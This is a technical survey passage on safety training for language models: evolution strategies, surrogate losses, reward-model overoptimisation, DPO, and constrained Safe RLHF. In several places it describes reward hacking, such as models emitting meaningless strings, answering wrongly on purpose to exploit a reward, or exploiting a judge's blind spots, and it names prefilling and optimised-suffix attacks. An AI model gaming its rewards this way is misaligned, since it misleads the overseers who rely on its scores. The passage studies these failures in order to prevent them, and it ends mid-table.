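Before 2025, ES experiments mostly involved networks with at most a few million weights and often used populations of 10,000 or more. Qiu and colleagues applied ES to seven language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. They trained the models on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 for a target of 950. They compared ES with GRPO, using groups of 8 and of 30, and with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that usually trains a second network to supply the baseline. Every method had the same number of training evaluations. They used the same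 ES settings for every model, but ran a small search for good settings for the other methods on each model.

Average accuracy across the seven models rose by 36.4 percentage points with ES, 21.4 with the better GRPO version and 17.9 with PPO. The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, started at 0.1%, so its sampled answers almost never earned a reward. GRPO raised its accuracy to at most 0.5% and ES to 14.4%. The ES result suggests that altering a model's weights can sometimes produce successes that sampling answers from the original model doesn't.

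A second experiment rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for answers as short as a reference answer, without checking whether they were correct. For the request "Name one primary color", any three characters would earn as much as "Red". GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues saw no such answers from ES, even though it had no KL penalty. In four runs of each method at similar rewards (0.919 for ES and 0.911 for GRPO with a stronger penalty), the KL divergence from the starting model was about half as large for ES. The standard deviation of the reward between runs was 0.008 for ES and 0.038 for GRPO.

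Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick is harder for ES to find because altered copies of a cheating model usually cheat badly. They also hypothesise that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward better than noise in the tokens does, but say this still needs direct evidence. It's also unclear why 30 copies are enough for billions of weights. They suggest that only a few directions may matter for fine-tuning, in which case the cosine calculated above would understate how useful each step is.

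These tasks provide little direct evidence about safety. They show that ES can train models of this size on a score that has no gradient, and that it can outperform GRPO on some of the tasks.

### An objective that relates two separate answers

Park and colleagues chose evolution strategies because their objective compares a model's factual answer with its separate claim about whether it knows the answer. The model earns one point if the factual answer is correct and another if the claim fits, meaning it said "yes" before a correct answer or "no" before a wrong one.

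If the reward were A alone, a model could earn the maximum by deliberately answering every question wrongly and saying each time that it didn't know. Adding C prevents this, because each such answer earns 1 under C + A, while a correct answer with an honest "yes" earns 2. So developers still have to design the reward with care, even though ES avoided one bad shortcut in Qiu and colleagues' length experiment.

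Park and colleagues trained five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on trivia questions. They measured self-knowledge with a statistic called d′, which compares how often a model claims to know the answer when it is right with how often it does so when it is wrong. A d′ of 0 means the two rates are the same, so the claims are uninformative, and a d′ of about 1 is moderate. The models scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 afterwards. For comparison, the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95.

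Two further tests suggest that the models learned more than a new tendency to say yes or no. Park and colleagues taught one model facts about invented events and then applied ES using only the ordinary trivia questions. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They also gave models a new instruction to reply "I don't know" when unsure. The 3-billion-weight model's choice of whether to answer or reply "I don't know" matched its knowledge in 78.1% of cases, up from 59.9%.

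The results show that ES suits such an objective, but they don't show that it needs ES. The probability of a pair of independently sampled answers is the product of their two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score-function gradient for a joint reward R is

R · [ ∇log π(y₁ | x₁) + ∇log π(y₂ | x₂) ]

A trainer can compute each term in its own run of the model. ES has a clearer advantage when a score, such as d′, describes a large batch as a whole, because it can give each altered model a single score without dividing the credit among hundreds of answers.

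### Zeroth-order steps for safety that survives small changes

Liu and colleagues used zeroth-order steps even though their safety loss had a usable gradient, because they wanted refusals to survive disturbances such as quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. They first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 ordinary gradient steps of safety training. They then found the layers where disturbances damaged safety most and applied zeroth-order steps to those layers.

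First-order training stops where the ordinary gradient is zero, even if the loss rises steeply a short distance away. Zeroth-order methods estimate the slope of the average loss over nearby weights, which can be nonzero at the same point. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, one suitably small zeroth-order step from such a point narrows the expected gap between the disturbed and undisturbed loss.

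The zeroth-order steps helped most clearly when both the weights and the intermediate values were reduced to 4 bits. According to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, harmful requests succeeded 37.0% of the time with the original model, 25.0% after the ordinary safety training and 17.7% after the zeroth-order steps. The classifier from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, gave 25.7%, 14.7% and 12.3%. Without any disturbance, the zeroth-order steps brought no improvement, and many of the other changes were around one percentage point, too small to mean much individually.

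Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. In a separate comparison, 100 ordinary steps followed by 10 zeroth-order steps gave lower average attack success under every disturbance than 110 ordinary steps. The zeroth-order stage of the main experiment took 152 seconds and 26 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,147 seconds and 82 gigabytes for the ordinary stage. Liu and colleagues found zeroth-order training too slow and unstable to replace ordinary safety training, so when the loss has a gradient, the method works better as a finishing step.

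### Restoring refusals in a reasoning model

The most direct test on a safety objective is Latif and colleagues' attempt to restore the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a small open model that its developers had trained heavily for reasoning. On harmful requests, 15.4% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was built from. Reasoning models of this type write out their reasoning, so Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if dangerous help appeared anywhere in it, even if the final answer was a refusal.

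Their method, ESPG, combines ES with a safety prompt during training and a pull back towards the starting weights. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, graded harmful content from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). For a harmful request the reward was

0.75 · (5 − grade of the answer) / 4 + 0.25 · (5 − grade of the reasoning) / 4

A refusal after fully harmful reasoning earned 0.75. For a harmless request, the reward rose from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully helpful answer, which discourages a model from refusing everything. A response without a final answer earned 0.

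The weights changed by

θ ← θ + αĝ − αλ(θ − θ_start)

where ĝ is the ES direction, α = 0.0005 and λ = 10. At each step the last term removes 0.5% of the distance travelled so far. After 150 steps, less than half of the first update remains. A direction that keeps recurring can still build up, while random movement stops growing. Plain ES used λ = 0 and was otherwise identical.

ES and ESPG used 30 training prompts, 15 harmful and 15 harmless, and each of the 30 altered copies of the model answered 10 prompts per step. GRPO used the same reward and safety prompt but 1,000 training prompts, because it had learned nothing from the 30. All three runs lasted 300 steps, and Latif and colleagues chose the model from step 150 of each run for testing, based on scores on 40 validation prompts. For the test, they removed the safety prompt and collected eight responses to each of 200 new harmful requests.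 They also used MATH-200, a set of 200 mathematics problems, to check whether the models could still reason well.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | MATH-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | – | 93.0% |
| Plain ES | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) | 88.0% |

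ESPG brought the unsafe rate slightly below that of the model VibeThinker was built from, and reduced the number of correct answers by one out of 200. GRPO reduced it by ten, partly because it left more problems without a final answer.

The table is weak evidence that ES is better than GRPO. Plain ES had no clear effect on safety either, since its interval includes zero.

The best-controlled comparison is between ESPG and plain ES, which differed only in ESPG's pull towards the starting weights. ESPG's unsafe rate was 3.8 points lower (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1). This is evidence that the pull itself lowers the unsafe rate, which makes sense if most of each ES step is random movement. Latif and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved, so this explanation is untested.

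The GRPO comparison has other problems. The GRPO run used different training prompts, a different mix of harmful and harmless requests, and 19,200 training responses against 90,000 for ESPG. It also reached the highest training reward of the three (0.855, against 0.793 and 0.784 for the two ES runs) but did not measurably improve on the test. Tests with one response per prompt were too unstable to rank the methods. In one, the GRPO model scored 3.0 points worse than the starting model, and in a repeat with the same weights and settings it scored 5.5 points better.

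Latif and colleagues trained only one run per method, so it is unknown how much the results vary with the random seed. They had also checked earlier experiments on the same 200 test requests, which may have influenced their choices. All three runs in the table used the safety prompt in training. They also made an exploratory run without it, but did not match that run to the others, so it cannot show how much the prompt contributed.

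The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the test verdicts, using nearly the same criteria, so ESPG may have partly learned what this judge overlooks. Results from a different judge, the one in the SORRY-Bench test set, are somewhat reassuring. VibeThinker fulfilled 38.5% of harmful requests and the ESPG version 19.0%, though the two measurements may not have used the same settings.

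Latif and colleagues estimate that ESPG needed slightly less computation than GRPO (3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations against 4.4 × 10¹⁷), but their estimate leaves out the judge. ESPG had 4.7 times as many responses to grade, so it could easily cost more when the judge is a large commercial model, and 90,000 verdicts would be impractical for human reviewers. Latif and colleagues also did not measure whether the repaired model refuses more harmless requests, so part of the improvement could come from excessive caution.

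## Replacing the objective with one that can be trained

The estimators described so far keep the original score, but they require extra samples and introduce noise. Developers often avoid these problems by training on a surrogate objective, which may not match the target objective. Mathematicians have worked out when a surrogate can be trusted for simple classifiers. Most surrogates in safety training have no comparable guarantee, and some have made models less safe.

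### Smooth replacements for counting mistakes

Suppose a filter gives each message a score s and blocks the message if s is above 0. Harmful messages have the label +1 and harmless ones −1. The margin m is the label times the score, so it is positive when the filter is right. The error is 1 if m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient training cannot use it to improve the filter. *Deep learning* (2021) gives two standard surrogates for this error, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). Both grow steadily as the margin becomes more negative.

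*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) defines classification calibration, the property that such a surrogate needs. (This differs from the calibrated confidence discussed at the end of this section.) A surrogate has this property if, at every input where one label is more likely than the other, the lowest average loss achievable with a score of the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest achievable with any score.

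Suppose 70% of the messages with a certain wording are harmful. For a score s between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss is 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3(1 + s) = 1 − 0.4s. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.6 at s = 1 and is above 1 for every negative score. Minimising it therefore leads the filter to block these messages, which also produces the fewest errors.

Bartlett and his co-authors found that a convex loss, one whose curve never bends downwards, is calibrated exactly when its slope at m = 0 exists and is negative. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) lists the hinge, logistic and squared losses among those that meet this condition.

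Calibration also limits how much error can remain when training stops early. In the form given by *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014), the bound is

ψ(error above the minimum) ≤ surrogate loss above the minimum

where the function ψ depends on the surrogate. For the hinge loss ψ(z) = z, so a loss within 0.02 of its minimum guarantees an error rate within 2 percentage points of the best possible. For the logistic loss ψ(z) is roughly z²/2, and the same 0.02 allows the error rate to be about 20 points above the best.

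The squared loss passes the test even though, in Grosse's example, it penalised a correct and very confident answer. The guarantee assumes that the model can set each input's score freely. A more limited model may have to worsen its score on one input to improve it on another, and minimising the squared loss can then worsen the score on the wrong input.

### Mistakes that a small disturbance can cause

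Safety often requires a stricter count, in which an answer is an error if a small change to the input, of size at most γ, could make it wrong. Bao and colleagues studied linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1, on inputs of length at most 1. For these classifiers, an answer is an error under the stricter count exactly when m ≤ γ, so a score within γ of 0 is an error whichever label is correct.

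They proved that no convex loss of the margin is calibrated for this error, for any γ between 0 and 1, if the data can have any distribution. The proof turns on inputs whose two labels are equally likely. There, the average of a convex loss is symmetric around s = 0 and has a minimum at 0, inside the forbidden band. With γ = 0.1, the numbers for one such input are:

| Score s | Average robust error | Average logistic loss | Average shifted sigmoid loss |
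|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.616 |

The logistic loss is lower at the worse score. The last column uses 1/(1 + e^(m − 0.5)), an S-shaped curve shifted half a unit to the right, which is lower at the better score. Bao and colleagues showed that this loss is calibrated for any positive shift, but not without the shift. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) also shows that the unshifted loss is not calibrated. However, the S-shaped curve is nearly flat where the margin is very negative, so the worst mistakes produce very small gradients.

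Engineers usually train robust networks on the highest value that a convex loss takes among all permitted changes to the input. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) proved in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that this surrogate isn't calibrated either if the convex loss never rises with the margin and the model family meets two conditions. The family must include the function that is 0 everywhere, and for each input it must include one function that gives every permitted version of that input a positive score and another that gives every version a negative score. Networks with one hidden layer meet both conditions. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends the negative results to a weaker definition of calibration.

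Even a calibrated surrogate may fail here, because calibration is defined for each input separately. Consistency is a stronger property, which means that as the average surrogate loss over all the data approaches its minimum, the average error also approaches its minimum. Awasthi and colleagues constructed data with unevenly distributed label noise on which every continuous loss of the margin leads a linear classifier away from the most robust solution. Bao and colleagues originally claimed that their calibrated losses were consistent, but withdrew the claim in a rewritten version of their paper.

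These results allow for very unfavourable data. Convex losses can be calibrated if one label is clearly more likely at every input. For example, the logistic loss with γ = 0.1 is calibrated if the more likely label always has a probability above about 52.5%. Theory alone also doesn't settle which loss to use. When Bao and colleagues trained models to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, the shifted sigmoid loss gave a lower robust error than the logistic loss on eight of nine pairs, but a higher one than the uncalibrated hinge loss on seven.

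The theorems are about classifiers and small numerical changes, so they don't directly cover a chatbot and a reworded request. They do mean that a falling loss in robustness training is weak evidence by itself, and that developers still have to attack the model and count its failures.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

For language models, the most common surrogate is a reward model, a network that learns to predict people's choices between two answers. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and sets

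P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the refusal example. A difference of 1 means that people choose the first answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons reveal only differences between answers to one prompt.

Training minimises −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. This is the logistic loss again, with the difference in reward as the margin, so it is a calibrated surrogate for predicting choices between two answers. But developers use the reward model to train a policy that will search for the highest reward among all possible answers.

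The difference matters because the policy can end up producing answers that were rare in the comparison data. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) analyse this gap in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy, scaled from 0 to 1.

Suppose that refusing a dangerous request has a true reward of 1 and answering it harmfully has a true reward of 0. The training data consist only of refusals and harmful answers to this request, and one example in 10,000 is a harmful answer in a strange style, such as with an emoji in place of every space. The reward model gives answers in this style a reward of 2 and is exactly right on everything else, so its average error is only 0.0002. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will always answer harmfully in the strange style, and its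 regret is 1.

A low enough average error rules this out if the training data give every possible answer some probability. How low the error must be depends on how rare the rarest answer is. If that answer makes up one millionth of the data and the developer wants regret below 0.1, the paper's guarantee applies only if the average error is below about 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues show that this bound can't be loosened by more than a factor of √2.

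Collecting better-chosen data does not always help. If there are 100 harmful styles with nothing in common, at least one makes up 1% of the data or less. Fluri and colleagues use this counting argument to prove that when there are enough separate bad policies, no data distribution is safe for a given average error.

The usual precaution is a KL penalty, here with weight β. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty is known exactly:

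π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the starting model refuses 99.99% of the time and uses the strange harmful style the rest of the time, that style appears in about 0.07% of answers with β = 0.5 and 69% with β = 0.1. A strong penalty helps, but it also limits wanted changes. Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed penalty strength, some data distributions permit the failure.

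Their analysis assumes the worst reward model possible for a given average error. Real training may rarely produce such a model, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. A policy can also learn slowly from an accurate reward model if the model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy usually produces.

### How over-optimisation develops

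Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements of every trained policy would have cost too much, so they used one large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained policies against the smaller models. During policy training, the reward from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

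They described the gold reward with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data:

- choosing the best of n sampled answers: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

With made-up constants a = 1 and b = 0.1, the first formula peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to 0 at d = 10. Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better results. Gao and his co-authors found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping earlier, and did not raise the gold reward a policy reached at a given distance.

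When the target is real human judgement, nobody knows in advance where the peak is, and the reward seen in training keeps rising after it. Developers therefore need a separate measurement that training doesn't use. They can also reduce the problem by combining several reward models, so that a policy has to score well on all of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this doesn't remove the problem, because reward models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

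These experiments used general preferences about answers. The mechanism should work the same way when the reward comes from a learned judge of harmfulness, but the constants a and b would have to be measured again.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in the paper *Direct Preference Optimization*, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for π* above. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy would be the best one:

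r(x, y) = β ln[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the trained policy π in the place of π* gives the loss for one pair:

L = −ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

DPO's objective is fully differentiable, and the model doesn't have to generate any answers during training, so DPO takes less compute and is more stable than reinforcement learning.

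However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, which can widen while both become less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 2 during training and the rejected answer's falls by 5. With β = 0.1, the quantity inside σ goes from 0 to 0.1 × (−2 + 5) = 0.3, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554. The loss would have fallen by the same amount if the preferred answer's log-probability had risen by 3 and the rejected answer's had not changed.

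In the first case, the preferred answer now has 13.5% of its former probability. If the two answers started with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, they end at about 0.04 and 0.001, and the total probability of all other answers rises from 0.5 to 0.96. The loss for this pair does not depend on what those other answers are, so they could be better refusals or detailed instructions for something dangerous.

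Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". They also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was strongest for pairs of answers that the model represents similarly internally, and removing those pairs from the data largely prevented the harm. Developers who keep using DPO should therefore look closely at pairs in which both answers are refusals.

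A low DPO loss also doesn't mean the model ranks answers correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

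Much of this is due to the starting model. Suppose it gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. After the changes in the example above, these become −62 and −55, so the model still favours the rejected answer. To reverse the order, the gap has to change by more than 10, which at β = 0.1 requires a loss below 0.313 for this pair. Training can reduce the average loss considerably without reversing the order of pairs that start in the wrong order.

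Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality rises and then falls with distance from the starting model, as it does with a separate reward model. The decline often began before the first pass through the data was complete.

### Separate objectives for refusals and harmful answers

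A more direct remedy is to stop relying on the gap. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, first examine how strongly DPO pushes a safe answer up. They write ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ (in different symbols) for the probability of the safe and the harmful answer divided by its starting value. Apart from a constant, DPO multiplies its push on both answers by

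ρ⁻^β / (ρ⁺^β + ρ⁻^β)

This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap widens. In the example with falls of 2 and 5 it is 0.43, and at a gap of 50 it is 0.007. Long answers can reach gaps of that size because their log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens. DPO therefore almost stops updating the model on a refusal once the harmful answer is far enough behind, even if the refusal is still unlikely.

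Their method, DOOR, adds together two losses. The first is supervised fine-tuning on the refusal, with a change to the prompt. It takes the dangerous request, attaches between one and a fixed maximum number of tokens from a harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse from there. This prepares the model for prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The second loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer:

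−(2/β) · ln σ( −β ln[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

This loss pushes less strongly against the harmful answer as that answer becomes rarer. Reversing the sign of the ordinary training loss would instead keep pushing without limit, which tends to damage the whole model.

The multiplier on the refusal's log-probability is now 1 throughout training, so its gradient shrinks only as the refusal's probability approaches 1, as it should. The total loss can still fall while the refusal becomes less likely. If the log-probabilities fall by 2 and 5 as before, with β = 0.1 and no attached text, the first part of the loss rises by 2 and the second falls by 4.4, for a net fall of 2.4. But the gradient keeps a full-strength term that makes the refusal more likely, so training is less likely to remain in such a state.

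A variant gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "Sorry" or "However". In the simplest setting, the weight is the token's probability under a safer model divided by its probability under the starting model. If the safer model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and the starting model gives it 0.2, the weight is 3. In practice a DPO-trained model can serve as the safer model, so the variant still depends partly on DPO, the surrogate it is meant to improve.

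Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and report large reductions in successful attacks, especially prefilling attacks and attacks that append an optimised string to the request. The gradient analysis treats an answer as a single token, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size in real models.

### Surrogates for general ability

To preserve general ability, Zhao and colleagues add a third loss, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmless requests, and minimise

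α · (safety loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless examples)

The developer fixes the weight α before training, whereas the multipliers used to enforce limits change during training. If α is too high, the model loses ability, and if it is too low, the safety training has little effect.

Sun and colleagues compute the gradient of each of their losses on general examples, and remove from the safety gradient any component along those gradients. In a model with two parameters, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the general gradient lies along the first axis, the update uses (0, 4). A very small step in that direction leaves the general loss unchanged. Larger steps can still change it, and the general gradients change as the model trains, so Sun and colleagues recompute them every few steps.

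They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Higher is better in every row:

| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, as a safety score | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Unsafe requests from WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
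| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The model kept nearly all its ability to follow instructions, but its general knowledge score fell further than with ordinary training. The trade-off was less favourable for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, where instruction following was 14 points better than after ordinary safety training but the WildChat safety score was 14 points worse.

The choice of general examples largely determines which abilities the model keeps. In a run with DPO alone on the Qwen model, ordinary training lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.3 to 1.6. The score was 1.9 when training protected a loss on helpful conversations, and 3.2 when it protected a loss on truthfulness examples. Abilities that no example represents are not protected, so developers need to test more abilities than the examples cover.

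With supervised fine-tuning, the method lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in 10,000 general examples instead took longer, at 4 hours 5 minutes, and diluted the safety training more in most of the comparisons.

### A reward for honest confidence

A model's stated confidence can be trained with a surrogate that has a mathematical guarantee. The model answers a question and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the penalty (q − c)².

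If the true chance of being right is p, the average charge is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the average penalty is lowest when the stated probability is the true one, q = p. With p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.39 for stating 0.99. A reward for correctness alone averages 0.6 for both statements, so training on it doesn't encourage honesty about uncertainty.

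Small changes to the formula destroy this property, even when the result looks just as reasonable. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and c, a model would learn to exaggerate, because with p = 0.6 the expected penalty is 0.48 for the honest statement and 0.40 for 0.99.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also favours informative confidence. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the others. If it gave a confidence of 0.6 every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right 60% of the time overall, but its average score would be 0.24. Giving 0.9 and 0.3 where they apply would lower the average to 0.15.

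Used alone, the score has the same loophole that Park and colleagues closed, because a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives no penalty. Adding a reward for correctness closes it here too. The total reward is then c − (q − c)², which averages p − p(1 − p) = p² for an honest model. This average rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

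Some scoring rules that encourage honest confidence do not work when combined with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic rule, which gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, also has the lowest average penalty when the stated confidence q is honest. But if the chance p of being right is 0.6, an honest answer would earn an average reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

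Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the combined Brier reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, answer, and then state a confidence. They compared this with training on correctness alone. Their main measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, this error was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 with the combined reward, at almost the same accuracy. The combined reward also improved calibration on kinds of questions that the models had not trained on, while training on correctness alone made it worse.

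Training still has to estimate the gradient of this reward, because the model writes its confidence as text. The advantage is that maximising the average reward produces the wanted behaviour, at least when the model can reach the maximum. Like other graded scores, the reward also distinguishes between answers that a yes/no judge would treat alike.

The guarantee depends on the source of c. On questions with known answers, c indicates whether the model's answer is correct. If a reviewer or another model decides which answers are right, training teaches the model to predict whether that judge will approve. A model that has learned that its judge overlooks a certain kind of error would then score highest by stating high confidence in answers that contain it.

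## Training for limits, rare failures and worst cases

Training optimises the average of the rewards and losses described so far, and an average can improve while some answers remain dangerous. Developers can set stricter requirements by limiting the average harm, limiting the harm for every prompt, training on the worst few per cent of answers, or requiring a safe answer to every wording that anyone might try. Training gets harder in roughly that order, because fewer of the sampled answers show whether the model meets the requirement.

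### A limit on average harm

Most work on limits starts from Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, it separates helpfulness from harm by training a reward model R on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model C on comparisons of harm. If C learned only from comparisons, a limit on it would have no fixed meaning, so it also learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. These labels set the boundary at zero, so a positive cost means the answer is unsafe.

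The training problem is

maximise E[R] − β · KL, subject to E[C] ≤ 0

where E is the average over prompts and sampled answers, and the KL term penalises drift from the starting model. Gradient ascent has no direct way to respect such a condition. The standard remedy is a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price on harm:

L(θ, λ) = E[R] − β · KL − λ · E[C]

Training alternates between two updates:

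θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ, λ)

λ ← max(0, λ + η′ · E[C])

With λ fixed, the first update is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − λC, so the score-function estimator works unchanged. The second update raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below. For example, if λ = 0.5, η′ = 0.5 and the average cost is 0.8, λ rises to 0.9. If the average cost then drops to −0.4, λ falls to 0.7.

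The price and the policy can oscillate. While the model breaks the limit, λ keeps rising, and it is still high when the model reaches the limit, so training makes the model more cautious than it needs to be. Then λ falls too far and the violations return. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain this with a simple game in which one update raises a product and the other lowers it. For single numbers x and y and a step size a, it is

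x ← x + a·y,  y ← y − a·x

The solution is x = y = 0, but every step multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 + a². With a = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step and reaches 145 times its starting value after 1,000 steps. For problems of this type, standard theory guarantees only that the average of the points from all the steps approaches the solution, but developers release the model from the last step.

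Li and colleagues damp the oscillation with an optimistic update, which replaces the current gradient gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. If the average cost was 0.5 at the previous step and is 0.3 now, the plain rule uses 0.3 and the optimistic rule uses 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, so λ grows more slowly even before the model reaches the limit. In the theoretical version, the policy update is optimistic too. They proved that the last policy then converges to the solution if the scores are bounded, the starting model gives every answer at least some minimum probability, and some policy stays strictly within every limit. For neural networks, the proof guarantees only that training ends near the solution, at a distance that depends on the errors in estimating each update.

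They tested the method on Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the limit and scored better than the plain one on both helpfulness and safety. However, they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the plain version unstable. The test shows that the optimistic version works even with badly chosen step sizes, but the plain version might have done as well with smaller steps.

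Another way to avoid oscillation is to calculate λ before training. For a fixed λ, the best policy is given by the formula in the previous section, with R − λC as the reward. One-shot methods use that formula to find the right λ. This requires assuming that the network can produce any distribution over answers, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic for a large language model.

### A limit for every prompt

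Even a stable multiplier enforces only the limit the developer wrote down. Suppose a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −1.0 and +0.8. The average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero, so λ falls and training puts more weight on helpfulness, although the second answer is still unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. A stricter limit on the average may not help, because training could meet a limit of −0.5 by lowering the first cost to −1.8 and leaving the second unchanged.

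Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). The two costs become 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4. An extremely safe answer can no longer offset an unsafe one, so the average can reach zero only if no answer is unsafe.

The usual theory for λ requires a policy that meets the limit with room to spare, but none exists here because an average of max(C, 0) is never below zero. RePO therefore treats λ as a penalty that grows with every violation, up to a cap, and never falls. In practice, it splits each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It uses the safe answers to update the model for helpfulness alone. For unsafe answers, the update combines helpfulness and harm in the proportions 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which are 20% and 80% when λ = 4.

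Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a DPO-based method that also limits average harm. They measured harm with the same cost model they used in training, and used GPT-4 for a separate evaluation on a partly different set of prompts.

| Model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
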